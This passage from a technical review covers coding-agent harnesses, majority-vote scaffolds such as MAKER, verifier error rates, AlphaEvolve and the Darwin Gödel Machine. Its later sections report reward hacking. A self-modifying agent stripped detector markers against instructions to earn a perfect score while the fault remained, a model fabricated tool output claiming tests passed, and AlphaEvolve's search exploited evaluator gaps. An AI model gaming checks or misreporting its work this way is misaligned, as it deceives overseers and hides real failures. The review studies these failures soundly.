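These percentages divide up different things, so they can't be compared directly. Koc and colleagues analysed average scores, each over 900 runs, so most of the luck in single attempts had already averaged out. The figures for *SWE-Bench Pro V2* are for single attempts, each either solved or failed. Task difficulty accounts for 31.7% of the variance in those outcomes, and 65.0% is variation from one attempt to the next that neither the model nor the harness explains on average.

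A difference between harnesses can be useful even when it explains only a small share of the variance in single outcomes. If half of all attempts ran in a harness with an 85% success rate and half in one with 95%, the choice of harness would explain only 2.8% of the variance, because even the worse harness usually succeeds and the better one sometimes fails. The 0.3% of variance explained by the harness in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* corresponds to average scores of 92.2% for Pi, 94.3% for mini-SWE-agent and 95.2% for OpenCode. These averages span 3 points, slightly more than the 2.4 points in *ShellBench*.

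The model's share also depends on which models a study includes. The eleven models in *ShellBench* range from very weak to very strong, which makes almost any other factor look negligible. Among the best five, tested with the same harnesses on the same tasks, the harness accounts for 16.5%. That figure is more relevant to a company choosing between two leading models.

### Why the studies disagree

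Large effects tend to appear when one of the harnesses lacks something the model needs. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. The score reflects whether the harness was properly connected much more than how it was designed. Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent all let a model read files, change them, run tests and see the results. Once those functions work, differences in prompts and tools seem to matter much less for a capable model.

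*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to detect such faults. It measures the valid completion rate, which is the share of runs that end normally and produce something the grader can read. This is separate from solving the task, because an agent can finish properly with a wrong answer or earn credit even though its run crashed. A low rate suggests a problem in how the model and harness work together, and should expose failures like OpenCode's cut-off replies. Across four harnesses and four main models, the best harness for solving tasks was sometimes different from the one with the highest valid completion rate.

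Test conditions can also hide or exaggerate a harness's effects. Liu and Han discarded their early runs with web access because DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the published fix in 71% of attempts. A harness with better web tools would have scored higher by making it easier to copy the answer. Dan and colleagues cut off the internet for the same reason. The precaution was necessary, but it kept both studies from measuring the benefit of good search tools, which may have helped Opus on GAIA.

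A scaffold's measured effect also depends on the budget. Lewis's context shortening helped only when the window was too small for the full history. Dan and colleagues allowed a window of a million tokens and set no limit on steps, so a wasteful harness could still reach the answer, but at a higher cost. Gundlach and colleagues compared accuracy at equal cost, so the same waste counted against the scaffold's accuracy. Both methods are sound, but the second will show larger scaffold effects from the same runs.

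The last source of disagreement is averaging over models. Zhang and colleagues define the effect of a particular pairing as whatever remains after subtracting the general quality of the model and of the harness. For a score *v* of model *m* in harness *h*,

*Δ_{m,h} = v_{m,h} − v_{m,·} − v_{·,h} + v_{·,·}*

where a dot stands for an average over all models or all harnesses. They apply it to valid completion rates, but it works equally well for the pass rates in *ShellBench*. GPT-6.1 Sol averages 61.4% there. Claude Code is 1.8 points below the average harness, so Sol should score about 59.6% in it. The actual score is 53.2%, which makes *Δ* about −6.4 points. Claude Code has the lowest average of the five harnesses, yet it gives the best score for five of the twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. An average close to zero can therefore conceal differences that a user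 of one model would notice.

For a capable model in a mature harness with enough budget, the evidence suggests that swapping the harness makes a difference of a few points or less on average. Single pairings can be 8 to 14 points apart, and the cost can double or quadruple. The 28-point and hundredfold figures come from comparisons in which the tools differed or the baseline suited the task poorly, so they are better evidence of the damage a bad choice can do than of the gain from a typical swap.

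### Training one model in many harnesses

Developers can also try to make a model less dependent on its harness by training it in several. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes doing this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. The model was trained in OpenCode, Pi, DeepSeek's own harness and several versions of Claude Code. Each harness ran in a sandbox with its own tools, and separate software converted its records into one format for the training program. DeepSeek then merged versions of the model trained in different harnesses and continued training from the merged model.

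DeepSeek tested the finished model in eight configurations. On DeepSWE v1.1, a programming benchmark, its scores ranged from 65.5% in OpenCode to 74.2% in mini-SWE-agent. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, they ranged from 84.1% in Codex to 90.6% in a minimal version of DeepSeek's harness. The 8.7-point range on DeepSWE is wide for one model, though DeepSeek calls the results robust. DeepSeek did not test a comparison model trained in only one harness, so it is unclear how much training in several harnesses helped. Liu and Han cite a study that offers some indirect evidence that it does help. Models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another, while the untuned models varied far less.

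The two sets of results for this model also differ on which harness suits it. OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks, but 8.7 points lower on DeepSWE. Their scores were almost equal on the 445 easier tasks. Knowing a model's best harness on one benchmark may therefore not be enough to choose one for different work.

### Reporting scores for the pair

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), a position paper that Liu and Han cite, calls for disclosure because rankings can change with the harness. Dan and colleagues already do a version of this by reporting each score for a combination of model, reasoning effort and harness, which they call a system. The 99.4% score, for example, is for Claude Opus 5 at extra-high effort in Claude Code.

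The choice of harness can change where DeepSeek's model ranks. Its score of 74.2% on DeepSWE puts it just above Claude Opus 5, which DeepSeek lists at 74.0%, but its 65.5% with OpenCode would put it below the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Some rankings on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard are also unstable. On GAIA, any two models keep the same order across two scaffolds only about 58% of the time, according to Gundlach and colleagues, compared with 50% by chance.

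Naming the harness makes a score interpretable, but measuring how much the harness contributed requires testing the same model in at least one other harness, as Starace recommends, and a rerun, as Liu and Han do. Gundlach and colleagues add that the right harness depends on the purpose. Someone predicting how a model will perform in a product should test it in the product's harness, while someone looking for the limits of its abilities should try several and take the best result. Koc and colleagues publish the full grid of models and harnesses for *ShellBench*, where GPT-6 Astra beats Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.3 points in Pi but loses to it by 7.6 in Claude Code. Results from only one of those harnesses would have shown a clear winner without showing that the ranking depends on the harness.

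## Splitting and voting: a million steps without an error

A scaffold designed around the model's error rate can improve results much more than swapping one finished harness for another, which usually moves coding scores by a few points. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a scaffold that let a small, cheap model solve the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 1,048,575 correct moves in a row. Reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, working alone, failed completely beyond about eight disks, or 255 moves. That comparison comes from *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), an announcement by Cognizant, whose AI lab developed MAKER with the University of Texas at Austin.

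### Why long tasks fail

The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least *2ⁿ − 1* moves, so each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves needed.

If a model makes each move correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, it makes *s* moves without an error with probability *pˢ*. For *p* = 0.99, this is 37% at 100 moves, 0.004% at 1,000 and about 10⁻⁴⁵⁷⁷ at 1,048,575. A 50% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error would require an average of fewer than one error in 1.5 million moves.

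Real models don't follow this curve exactly. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) cite evidence that the success rate on a whole task often differs from the product of the success rates on its parts, perhaps because a model continues from its own mistakes. Better instructions don't remove the problem. When *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supplied detailed pseudocode for a problem about lists of numbers, accuracy still fell as the lists grew.

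### One move per call, and a vote on every move

In MAKER, each call covers a single move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move of another disk. The model replies with its move and the resulting position, and the software copies both into the next prompt. Losing the history hurt Astra on ARC-AGI-3, but here the next move depends only on the current position and the previous move.

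The software requests each move several times and accepts an answer once it has *k* more votes than any other. An earlier form of this voting appeared in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022), which sampled several chains of thought for one question and kept the most common final answer. Voting beat a single chain of thought on every task with all four models tested. The 21-sample baseline in the ReAct experiments worked the same way.

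Self-consistency uses a single vote at the end, which helps little on a very long task because nearly every sample contains a mistake. If the chance of getting each move right is *p* = 0.99, only about one attempt in 23,000 completes 1,000 moves without an error. By Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, voting on stretches of that length would cost over 10,000 times as much as voting on single moves.

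MAKER also discards any reply that runs past 750 tokens or breaks the required format, and requests another. In early tests, confused reasoning tended to run long, and badly formatted answers often followed bad reasoning. One reply in the million-move run treated disk 2 as free to move although disk 1 lay on top of it. It therefore listed three legal moves when the strategy should have left only one, and kept repeating its reasoning until it hit a limit of 2,048 tokens.

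### How large a lead the vote needs

Suppose two answers compete, one right and one wrong, and each vote is right with probability *p*, independently of the rest. A sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead contains some number *w* of wrong votes and *w + k* right ones, so its probability is *pʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʷ*. Reversing every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability *pʷ(1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏ*. The original is *(p/(1 − p))ᵏ* times as likely as its reversal, whatever *w* is, so the same ratio holds between the total chances of a right and a wrong decision. One of the two answers must eventually win, and therefore

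*P(right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)*

Meyerson and colleagues obtain the same formula from the gambler's ruin problem in probability theory. Raising it to the power *s* gives the chance of completing the whole task. The number of calls per move is about *k/(2p − 1)*, because each vote adds *2p − 1* to the right answer's lead on average. For *p* = 0.99:

| Lead *k* | Wrong decisions | Success on all 1,048,575 moves | Calls per move |
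|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | about 10⁻⁴⁵⁷⁷ | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁷ | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

Each extra vote of lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times rarer, which is enough to pay for a task 99 times as long. The lead required therefore grows only with the logarithm of *s*. For a target probability *t* of finishing without an error, the smallest sufficient lead is

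*k_min = ⌈ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p)⌉*

where the brackets mean rounding up. The total number of calls grows in proportion to *s* ln *s*.

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves a similar result for a fixed number of votes per step and more than two possible answers. About *n* log *n* calls are enough for *n* steps if the samples are independent and the right answer is more likely than every wrong one by a fixed margin.

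### The million-move run

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured error rates on a random sample of moves. OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, which does no private reasoning, got 0.22% of them wrong. At that rate, *k* = 3 gives a 98.9% chance of finishing, above the researchers' 95% target. Sampling the model with little randomness nearly halved its error rate, from 0.40% to 0.22%, but also makes repeated votes more alike.

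Before the run, Meyerson and colleagues estimated that this set-up would cost $3,500. The reasoning model o3-mini made slightly fewer errors but would have cost $9,400 because its tokens are more expensive. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 18% of moves wrong and would have needed a lead of 12 votes, raising the estimate to $71,200. The open-weight gpt-oss-20B had the lowest estimate, $1,700, but the researchers found the service hosting it less reliable than OpenAI's.

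The run finished without an error, and nearly all the calls came in the first three rounds of voting. A simpler rule that accepts the first answer to reach three votes would also have solved the puzzle.

To test the discarding rule, the researchers analysed the first two votes on every move. Accuracy fell from roughly 99.9% to about 90% once a reply passed 700 tokens, but replies that long were too rare to affect the average much. The rule had a larger effect on how often both votes were wrong. If errors were independent and equally likely on every move, that should have happened on one or two moves at most. It happened on many more when the software kept long replies and repaired faulty formatting, and discarding those replies reduced the number.

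This evidence of clustering matters more than the check before the run, in which two passes over 10,000 moves shared no errors. If errors were independent, an error rate of 0.22% would produce only 0.05 shared errors on average in a sample of that size. Even if errors coincided ten times as often as that, the check would probably have found none.

### Moves that the model usually gets wrong

If a model is usually wrong, voting makes it less accurate. With *p* = 0.4, a single call is right 40% of the time. Requiring a lead of 3 votes reduces that to 23%, and requiring a lead of 10 reduces it to less than 2%. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) proves more generally that voting converges on the model's most likely answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

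Average accuracy can be high even when a task includes moves like this. If move *i* has its own probability *pᵢ*, the chance of finishing is the product of *1/(1 + ((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)ᵏ)* over all moves. A single move with *pᵢ* = 0.4 caps that chance at 23% for *k* = 3, even if the model makes no errors on other moves, and a larger *k* lowers the cap.

MAKER had one worrying case at move 10,241, which took 18 votes. The right move was to shift disk 2. Sample replies for two competing wrong answers both put disk 13 on the peg where disk 2 was on top, apparently because the model read the list of disks from the wrong end. The replies gave different resulting positions, so they counted as separate answers. If the positions had also matched, the vote would have been closer.

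Pushkin and Abbé came closest to an independent replication, and their findings show how much the result depends on the puzzle. They used one call per move and voting with a lead of 3, but did not discard suspicious replies. Their second puzzle, Checkers Jumping, has two blocks of *n* coloured pieces that must swap places along a row, which takes *(n + 1)² − 1* moves. OpenAI's o4-mini solved it in 76% of runs at *n* = 11 and 16% at *n* = 12, although the number of moves rose only from 143 to 168. The number of moves can't be the main cause of failure, because GPT-5.2 succeeded in every run at *n* = 14, in none at *n* = 15 and in 96% at *n* = 16.

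The failures came from a few moves that the model got wrong more than half the time. Usually it picked the right move but dropped or added a piece while copying a long row of identical pieces. In Towers of Hanoi every disk has its own number, which makes copying easier, and o4-mini's error rate stayed at or below 8% on every move with up to 12 disks. This kind of scaffold can therefore handle a million moves of similar difficulty more easily than 168 moves that include a few hard ones.

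Pushkin and Abbé's remedy, LEAD, begins with *n* separate predictions for each move. If they disagree, the model predicts eight moves ahead from the current position and from the one before it, and the software takes a new vote using those sequences' predictions for the disputed move. With LEAD, o4-mini solved 56% of puzzles at *n* = 12 and 76% at *n* = 13. At *n* = 13 a solution used 7.0 million tokens, compared with 1.5 million for ordinary voting.

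Unanimous wrong answers are still accepted, because only disagreement triggers the longer check. For GPT-5.2 at *n* = 17, the researchers had to compare 70 predictions per move, drawn from a stored pool, to catch enough of these errors. Discarding suspicious replies might not help, since a confident wrong answer can be short and correctly formatted.

### Errors that voters share

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), another design that splits tasks and votes on the parts, assumes that calls with different random seeds make independent errors. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, disputes this, finding that the same model with the same prompt repeats its systematic mistakes whatever the seed. If *ρ* is the average correlation between two votes' errors, *N* votes are worth only

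*N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)*

independent ones. Eight votes at *ρ* = 0.3 are worth 2.6. However large *N* becomes, the value never exceeds *1/ρ*, so a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about ten, as *Odds Law* (2026) points out. *Odds Law* also proves that correlation by itself only slows voting down. Errors remain in a very large vote only if some shared cause, such as an especially confusing position, pushes the voters' accuracy below 50%.

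*Model Capability Dominates* reports that trying to make the voters differ by assigning them different reasoning strategies, such as working backwards or starting with small cases, didn't work. Different models can also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between models from the same developer and between more accurate models.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Shared errors may not explain the whole shortfall, since a plain majority vote counts weak and strong models equally. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so an external test that could identify the right answer would have helped far more than adding another voter.

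The moves that were hard in Checkers Jumping differed considerably from model to model, so voting with a mix of models might work better there. Pushkin and Abbé suggest this but did not test it.

### When the plan isn't supplied

MAKER's prompts contained the complete strategy. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish finding a strategy from carrying it out, and claim only to have carried one out, which Cognizant calls "flawless execution of a known plan". A few lines of conventional code can list every move, and Pushkin and Abbé cite a report that models that fail to work through the puzzle themselves can write that code. MAKER therefore demonstrates error control, but it is a very expensive way to solve Towers of Hanoi.

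The puzzle is also unusually well suited to voting. The researchers knew every correct move and could measure *p* in advance, the position contained all the information a step needed, and two correct replies gave identical answers. In a software project, two good fixes rarely match character for character, so agreement is hard to count. Splitting the work can also remove information that a step needs.

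Meyerson and colleagues tried a version for tasks that don't come with a list of steps. Some model calls propose ways to split a problem in two, others vote on the proposals, and the process repeats until the pieces are small enough to solve and combine, again by voting. With gpt-4.1-mini, this version solved every test multiplication of two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. Multiplication has exact answers and a textbook method, so the experiment is weak evidence about open-ended work.

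*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) tested a setup in which a model, rather than software, carries information between steps. The task was to compute MD5, a function that turns data into a short fingerprint, through 196 dependent tool calls. One copy of gpt-oss-120b chose the calls and kept track of the intermediate numbers, while other copies did the arithmetic, with a majority vote over three samples for each operation. Runs failed overwhelmingly because the coordinating model carried a number forward incorrectly, and correcting all the arithmetic did not rescue those runs. MAKER avoids this weakness because ordinary software passes each position to the next call.

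## A model that proposes and a program that checks

A majority vote succeeds only when the right answer is the most common one, so in the Colombian law study it missed many answers that at least one model had found. If a program can check whether an answer is right, the right answer only has to appear once.

### The arithmetic of checking

A verifier is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer. Suppose each proposal from a model is right with probability *q*, independently of the others, and a sound verifier also accepts every right one. The chance that *n* proposals include a right one, which the verifier then finds, is

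*P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ*

With *q* = 0.05, a single proposal is wrong 19 times out of 20, but 50 proposals include a right one with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92.3%. In the other 7.7% of cases the scaffold returns nothing, which usually does less harm than a wrong answer. On average, only two or three of the 50 proposals would be right, so a majority vote would return a wrong answer if one came up more often.

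A verifier that rejects some right answers mainly costs time. If it rejects half of them, *q* is in effect 0.025, and 100 proposals restore the 92%. Accepting wrong answers does more damage. Let *f* be the probability that a wrong answer passes. If the scaffold returns the first proposal that passes, that proposal is right with probability

*P(right | accepted) = q / (q + (1 − q)f)*

For *q* = 0.05 and up to 50 proposals:

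| Wrong answers that pass (*f*) | Returns a right answer | Returns a wrong answer | Returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.3% | 0% | 7.7% |
| 1% | 80.1% | 15.2% | 4.7% |
| 5% | 51.0% | 48.4% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 34.5% | 65.5% | under 0.1% |

Even with a verifier that catches 95% of wrong answers, nearly half of the answers this scaffold returns are wrong. Generating more proposals doesn't lower that share, because *n* does not appear in the formula. For 95% of the returned answers to be right, the verifier could pass only about one in 360 wrong answers.

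### Tests that let bugs through

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured this effect on short programming tasks. They used each benchmark's ordinary tests as the verifier, then ran a much larger set of hidden tests on the programs that passed. The weaker a model was on a single try, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. In many cases, a weak model with unlimited tries could not match one try by GPT-4o, because even its passing programs were right less often than GPT-4o's unchecked ones. The models are now old, but the same limit applies to any pair of models that meets that condition.

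Stroebl and colleagues then counted a correct program as +1 and an incorrect one that passed as a loss of up to 8. The best number of tries was often below 10, and for some weak models it was zero. The formula above can't explain a best number between zero and unlimited tries, because if *q* and *f* are the same for every task, more tries either always help or never help. But real tasks differ in difficulty. Easy tasks get a passing program within a few tries, and the tasks that remain have a lower *q*, so later acceptances are more often wrong.

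*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) finds that stronger models more often produce wrong outputs that pass fixed checks. This is consistent with the previous finding if a stronger model's mistakes are more plausible but also much rarer. For example, 28% of accepted answers are wrong when *q* = 0.05 and *f* = 2%, but only 6% are when *q* = 0.6 and *f* = 10%. The paper recommends measuring the verifier's error rate again whenever the model changes. It also warns that adding more language models as judges can make wrong acceptances more likely when the judges share blind spots.

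### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, builds on earlier successes instead of making independent tries. Its forerunner, FunSearch (2023), used a language model to rewrite a single function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples. AlphaEvolve edits whole files of several hundred lines and needs thousands. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop. A user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluation function *h* that turns any version of the program into one or more scores. The scaffold then repeats five steps:

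1. It selects an earlier program from a database as the parent, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background that the user has provided.
3. A model proposes an edit, usually as blocks of old code paired with their replacements.
4. The scaffold applies the edit and runs *h* on the result, starting with cheap tests so that faulty programs drop out early.
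5. It stores the new program and its scores in the database.

The selection rule favours good programs but also keeps different kinds of program, so that the search does not narrow to one idea too early. In the 2025 experiments, the small model Gemini 2.0 Flash generated many proposals, and the larger Gemini 2.0 Pro generated fewer but better ones.

A toy calculation shows why the database matters. Suppose a good program is 15 improvements away from the starting one, and each call finds the next improvement with probability 0.05. The chance of getting all 15 in one proposal is 0.05¹⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻²⁰. If the database keeps each improvement, the search needs about 20 calls per improvement, or 300 in total. This only works if the score rises with each improvement. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which cylinders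 must be arranged so that they all touch one another. Scoring an arrangement by the distances between cylinders worked better than counting the pairs that touched, presumably because distances gave some credit for near misses.

For many mathematical problems, the evolving program is itself a search method. It receives the best solution so far and a time limit, such as 1,000 seconds, and *h* scores the solution it finds. One slow model call can therefore lead to millions of quick attempts by ordinary code.

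### What it found and how anyone could tell

The best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Strassen's 1969 method needs 49 when applied repeatedly. Used recursively on large *n* × *n* matrices, the new method lowers the number of multiplications from about *n*^2.807 to *n*^2.792. Methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but Novikov and colleagues point out that those methods don't work recursively. The search took 15 successive edits to the starting program. The evaluator rounded every entry of a candidate to an integer or half-integer so that an approximate solution could not pass as an exact one.

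AlphaEvolve also improved the best known methods for 13 other matrix sizes. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. One of the new constructions places 593 spheres around a central sphere in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record, and anyone can check such a construction without trusting the model or the search.

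The engineering results depend on weaker checks, and Google supplemented them. A simulator of Google's data centres scored rules for assigning jobs to machines, and Google tested the winning rule on recent workloads not used in the search. After deployment, the rule recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity that would otherwise have gone unused. The rule only ranks machines that the scheduler has already found suitable, so a bad rule would waste capacity but could not assign a job to a machine unable to run it. Another search made a calculation used in training Gemini 23% faster on average, which cut total training time by 1%. When AlphaEvolve edited compiled code, the evaluator compared outputs on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs.

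Novikov and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. In the "no evolution" condition, every prompt contained the same starting program, so each try was independent of the others. Both this change and leaving out the background information worsened results on the two problems they tested. Using only a small model or letting only one function change also worsened results on matrix multiplication. Each condition was averaged over three runs, so the comparisons are better evidence for the design as a whole than for any ranking of its parts.

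### How much comes from the search

Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. On an easy one, a cheaper model, at about a thirtieth of the price per output token, needed roughly twice as many calls as the more expensive one but could beat the published record for a few dollars. On a harder one, the cheaper model never found the most elaborate constructions. They also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited gaps in the evaluator's checks, such as when a function had to stay at or above zero everywhere but the evaluator checked only selected points.

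Some claims can't be checked by any single evaluator. One problem concerned sets of points that contain a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve needed a construction that works for infinitely many prime numbers, but *h* could test only a finite list. In the three-dimensional case, Google's reasoning system Deep Think derived a proof, and another system, AlphaProof, translated it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In four and five dimensions, the mathematicians had to check the proofs by hand.

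People also contribute more than the phrase "automated discovery" suggests. Georgiev and colleagues got much better results when an expert in the problem wrote the prompt. In one case, telling the system that a better construction existed was enough for it to find one. Georgiev and colleagues set up a typical problem in a few hours at most, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with AlphaEvolve, describes many months spent discovering which constraints and rewards led to valid solutions. Both accounts can be right if people can write an evaluator quickly but need much longer to find out what it fails to specify.

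The most searching examination of this kind of system comes from Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, who recorded 121 runs of four similar open-source systems on 16 tasks. At the median, about 30% of the lines added during a run were identical to lines that the same line of descent had already deleted. To separate new ideas from tuning, the researchers wrote a program as *p = s(θ)*, where *s* is its structure and *θ* the numbers in it, such as step sizes. They held one program's structure *s₀* fixed, tuned its numbers with a standard optimiser and compared the best score with that of the whole run:

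*Δ(s₀) = f_evo − f_tuned(s₀)*

Tuning the numbers in one program from the middle of a run, using only 24 evaluations, matched or beat the run's final score in 13 of 15 cases. On one geometry problem, the run had reached 0.521 and tuning reached 0.886. Much of the later search on these mathematical tasks was therefore an inefficient way to adjust numbers, though the search had produced the programs that were tuned. The four systems did not include AlphaEvolve, and the runs lasted only 100 iterations.

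The same study shows that a search can fit its evaluator too closely. On programming-contest problems, the systems were given their scores on public tests but judged on hidden ones. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, one system gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden tests, while another lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen.

AlphaEvolve's loop does not seem to depend on anything secret. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes an open-source version, reports results that match or beat AlphaEvolve's published ones on 5 of 9 benchmarks. Google has also extended its own system to more fields. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system helped a neural network for power-grid planning find workable solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14%, and reduced errors in detecting DNA variants by 30%. These are the company's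 own figures, without the experimental detail of the 2025 paper, but they show the range of problems for which people have written a scoring program.

### Planning, and a model that checks itself

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued for the same division of labour in planning. In their LLM-Modulo design, a model suggests a plan and external critics test it. For a delivery plan, one critic might check that a truck is at the depot before the plan calls for loading it. The scaffold passes any objection back to the model and requests a new plan. If the critics are sound, an accepted plan comes with a guarantee, but only for the problem as specified. The model may also help users complete a vague specification, and a mistake in that step could pass every critic.

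External critics helped in experiments by Kambhampati's group, but having the model criticize its own plans did not. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) cites two of the group's studies, one on checking plans and one on checking constraints, in which self-verification made performance worse.

A small calculation narrows down why. Suppose a plan is right with probability *q*, and a critic rejects right plans with probability *r* and passes wrong ones with probability *f*. If the model makes one fresh plan after a rejection, the chance of ending with a right plan is

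*q + q(1 − q)(1 − f − r)*

A perfect critic adds *q(1 − q)*. A critic that accepts or rejects plans by coin toss has *f + r* = 1 and changes nothing. Performance falls only if the critic rejects right plans more often than wrong ones, or if the revised plans are worse than fresh ones, perhaps because a mistaken objection in the prompt misleads the model. Kambhampati suggests that earlier reports of successful self-criticism often came from tasks where no formal check was possible, or where an external simulator did the checking rather than the model.

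These results date from early 2024, before companies released reasoning models, which often correct earlier steps in their private reasoning. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, in a harness with no critic, makes it hard to maintain that language models cannot plan, although the benchmark's games do show the result of every move. The finding that self-criticism hurts may not hold for reasoning models and needs new tests. The case for external checks is stronger, because reasoning models' usual mistake in the Checkers Jumping experiments was miscopying the row, and a few lines of code that apply the chosen move to the old row would catch every such error.

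### Turning the loop on the scaffold

A scaffold is also a program, so the same loop can edit it. The idea of a self-rewriting program is older than language models. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, changes its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Because such a proof is almost never possible in practice, *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced it with a benchmark score.

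The system began with a simple coding agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights stayed fixed. The agent could run commands and view or overwrite whole files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and those with few descendants. It used the chosen agent's test logs to propose a new feature, which the agent then added to its own code. Every new version that still ran and could edit code joined the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent, because a poor version sometimes led to a good one later.

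| Test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot (tasks in several programming languages), o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, with the agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, with the agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

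The gains carried over to models the search had not used, which is good evidence that the new code was generally useful. Gains also transferred between benchmarks, but much better in one direction than in the other. Two control versions improved less. In one, the original agent made all the edits, and the other kept only the latest agent instead of an archive.

Selection inflated at least one score. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search but only 30.7% on the whole benchmark, while the starting agent scored about the same on both. The starting agent was also deliberately weak. The improvements included viewing part of a file and replacing a specific piece of text, much like the editing commands that SWE-agent's designers wrote by hand. Zhang and colleagues anticipated that better models might make some of this engineering unnecessary, and by 2026 DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash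 was solving over 80% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with only mini-SWE-agent's shell.

### A perfect score without the fix

Zhang and colleagues also had the system try to fix a fault in the agent. With a very long context, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out an imaginary command and its output as plain text, including a report that all tests had passed, without running anything. To detect this, the agent's code added special markers to its record of each real tool call. If the model's own text contained those markers, it was imitating a tool call. An agent could earn 1 point for no imitations and another for using real tools in every call, for a maximum score of 2.0.

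One version reached 1.67 by improving the agent's handling of the fault. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after two edits, but it had removed the markers the detector looked for, despite instructions not to change them, and the fault remained. The agents in these runs could not see the detector's code while editing themselves. Gaming was more frequent in runs where the code was visible.

The detector was vulnerable because it relied on evidence from code that the agent could rewrite. A record of tool calls kept outside the agent would have closed this loophole. More broadly, repeated selection makes a system reliable only in what its verifier measures, and this limit applies to AlphaEvolve too. An exact check covers nearly everything that matters about a matrix multiplication method, but a coding agent's benchmark score doesn't measure whether its code is secure and readable or whether the agent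 accurately reports what it did.

### Harness search in 2026

Later work has made this kind of search more systematic. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, lists two successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by the promise of its whole line of descendants, while Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools in the middle of a task. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) states the general problem as

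*max_H J(M, H)*

where *J* is the expected score of a fixed model *M* in harness *H*.

*Meta-Harness* (2026) uses a coding agent to search for a better harness, and the agent can read the code, scores and complete logs of every earlier attempt. It argues that summaries are not enough, because a decision about what to store may cause a failure many steps later. Several earlier methods for improving prompts automatically worked from only 100 to 30,000 tokens of feedback per step. On a text-classification task, the resulting harness was more accurate than one from a leading earlier method and used less context.

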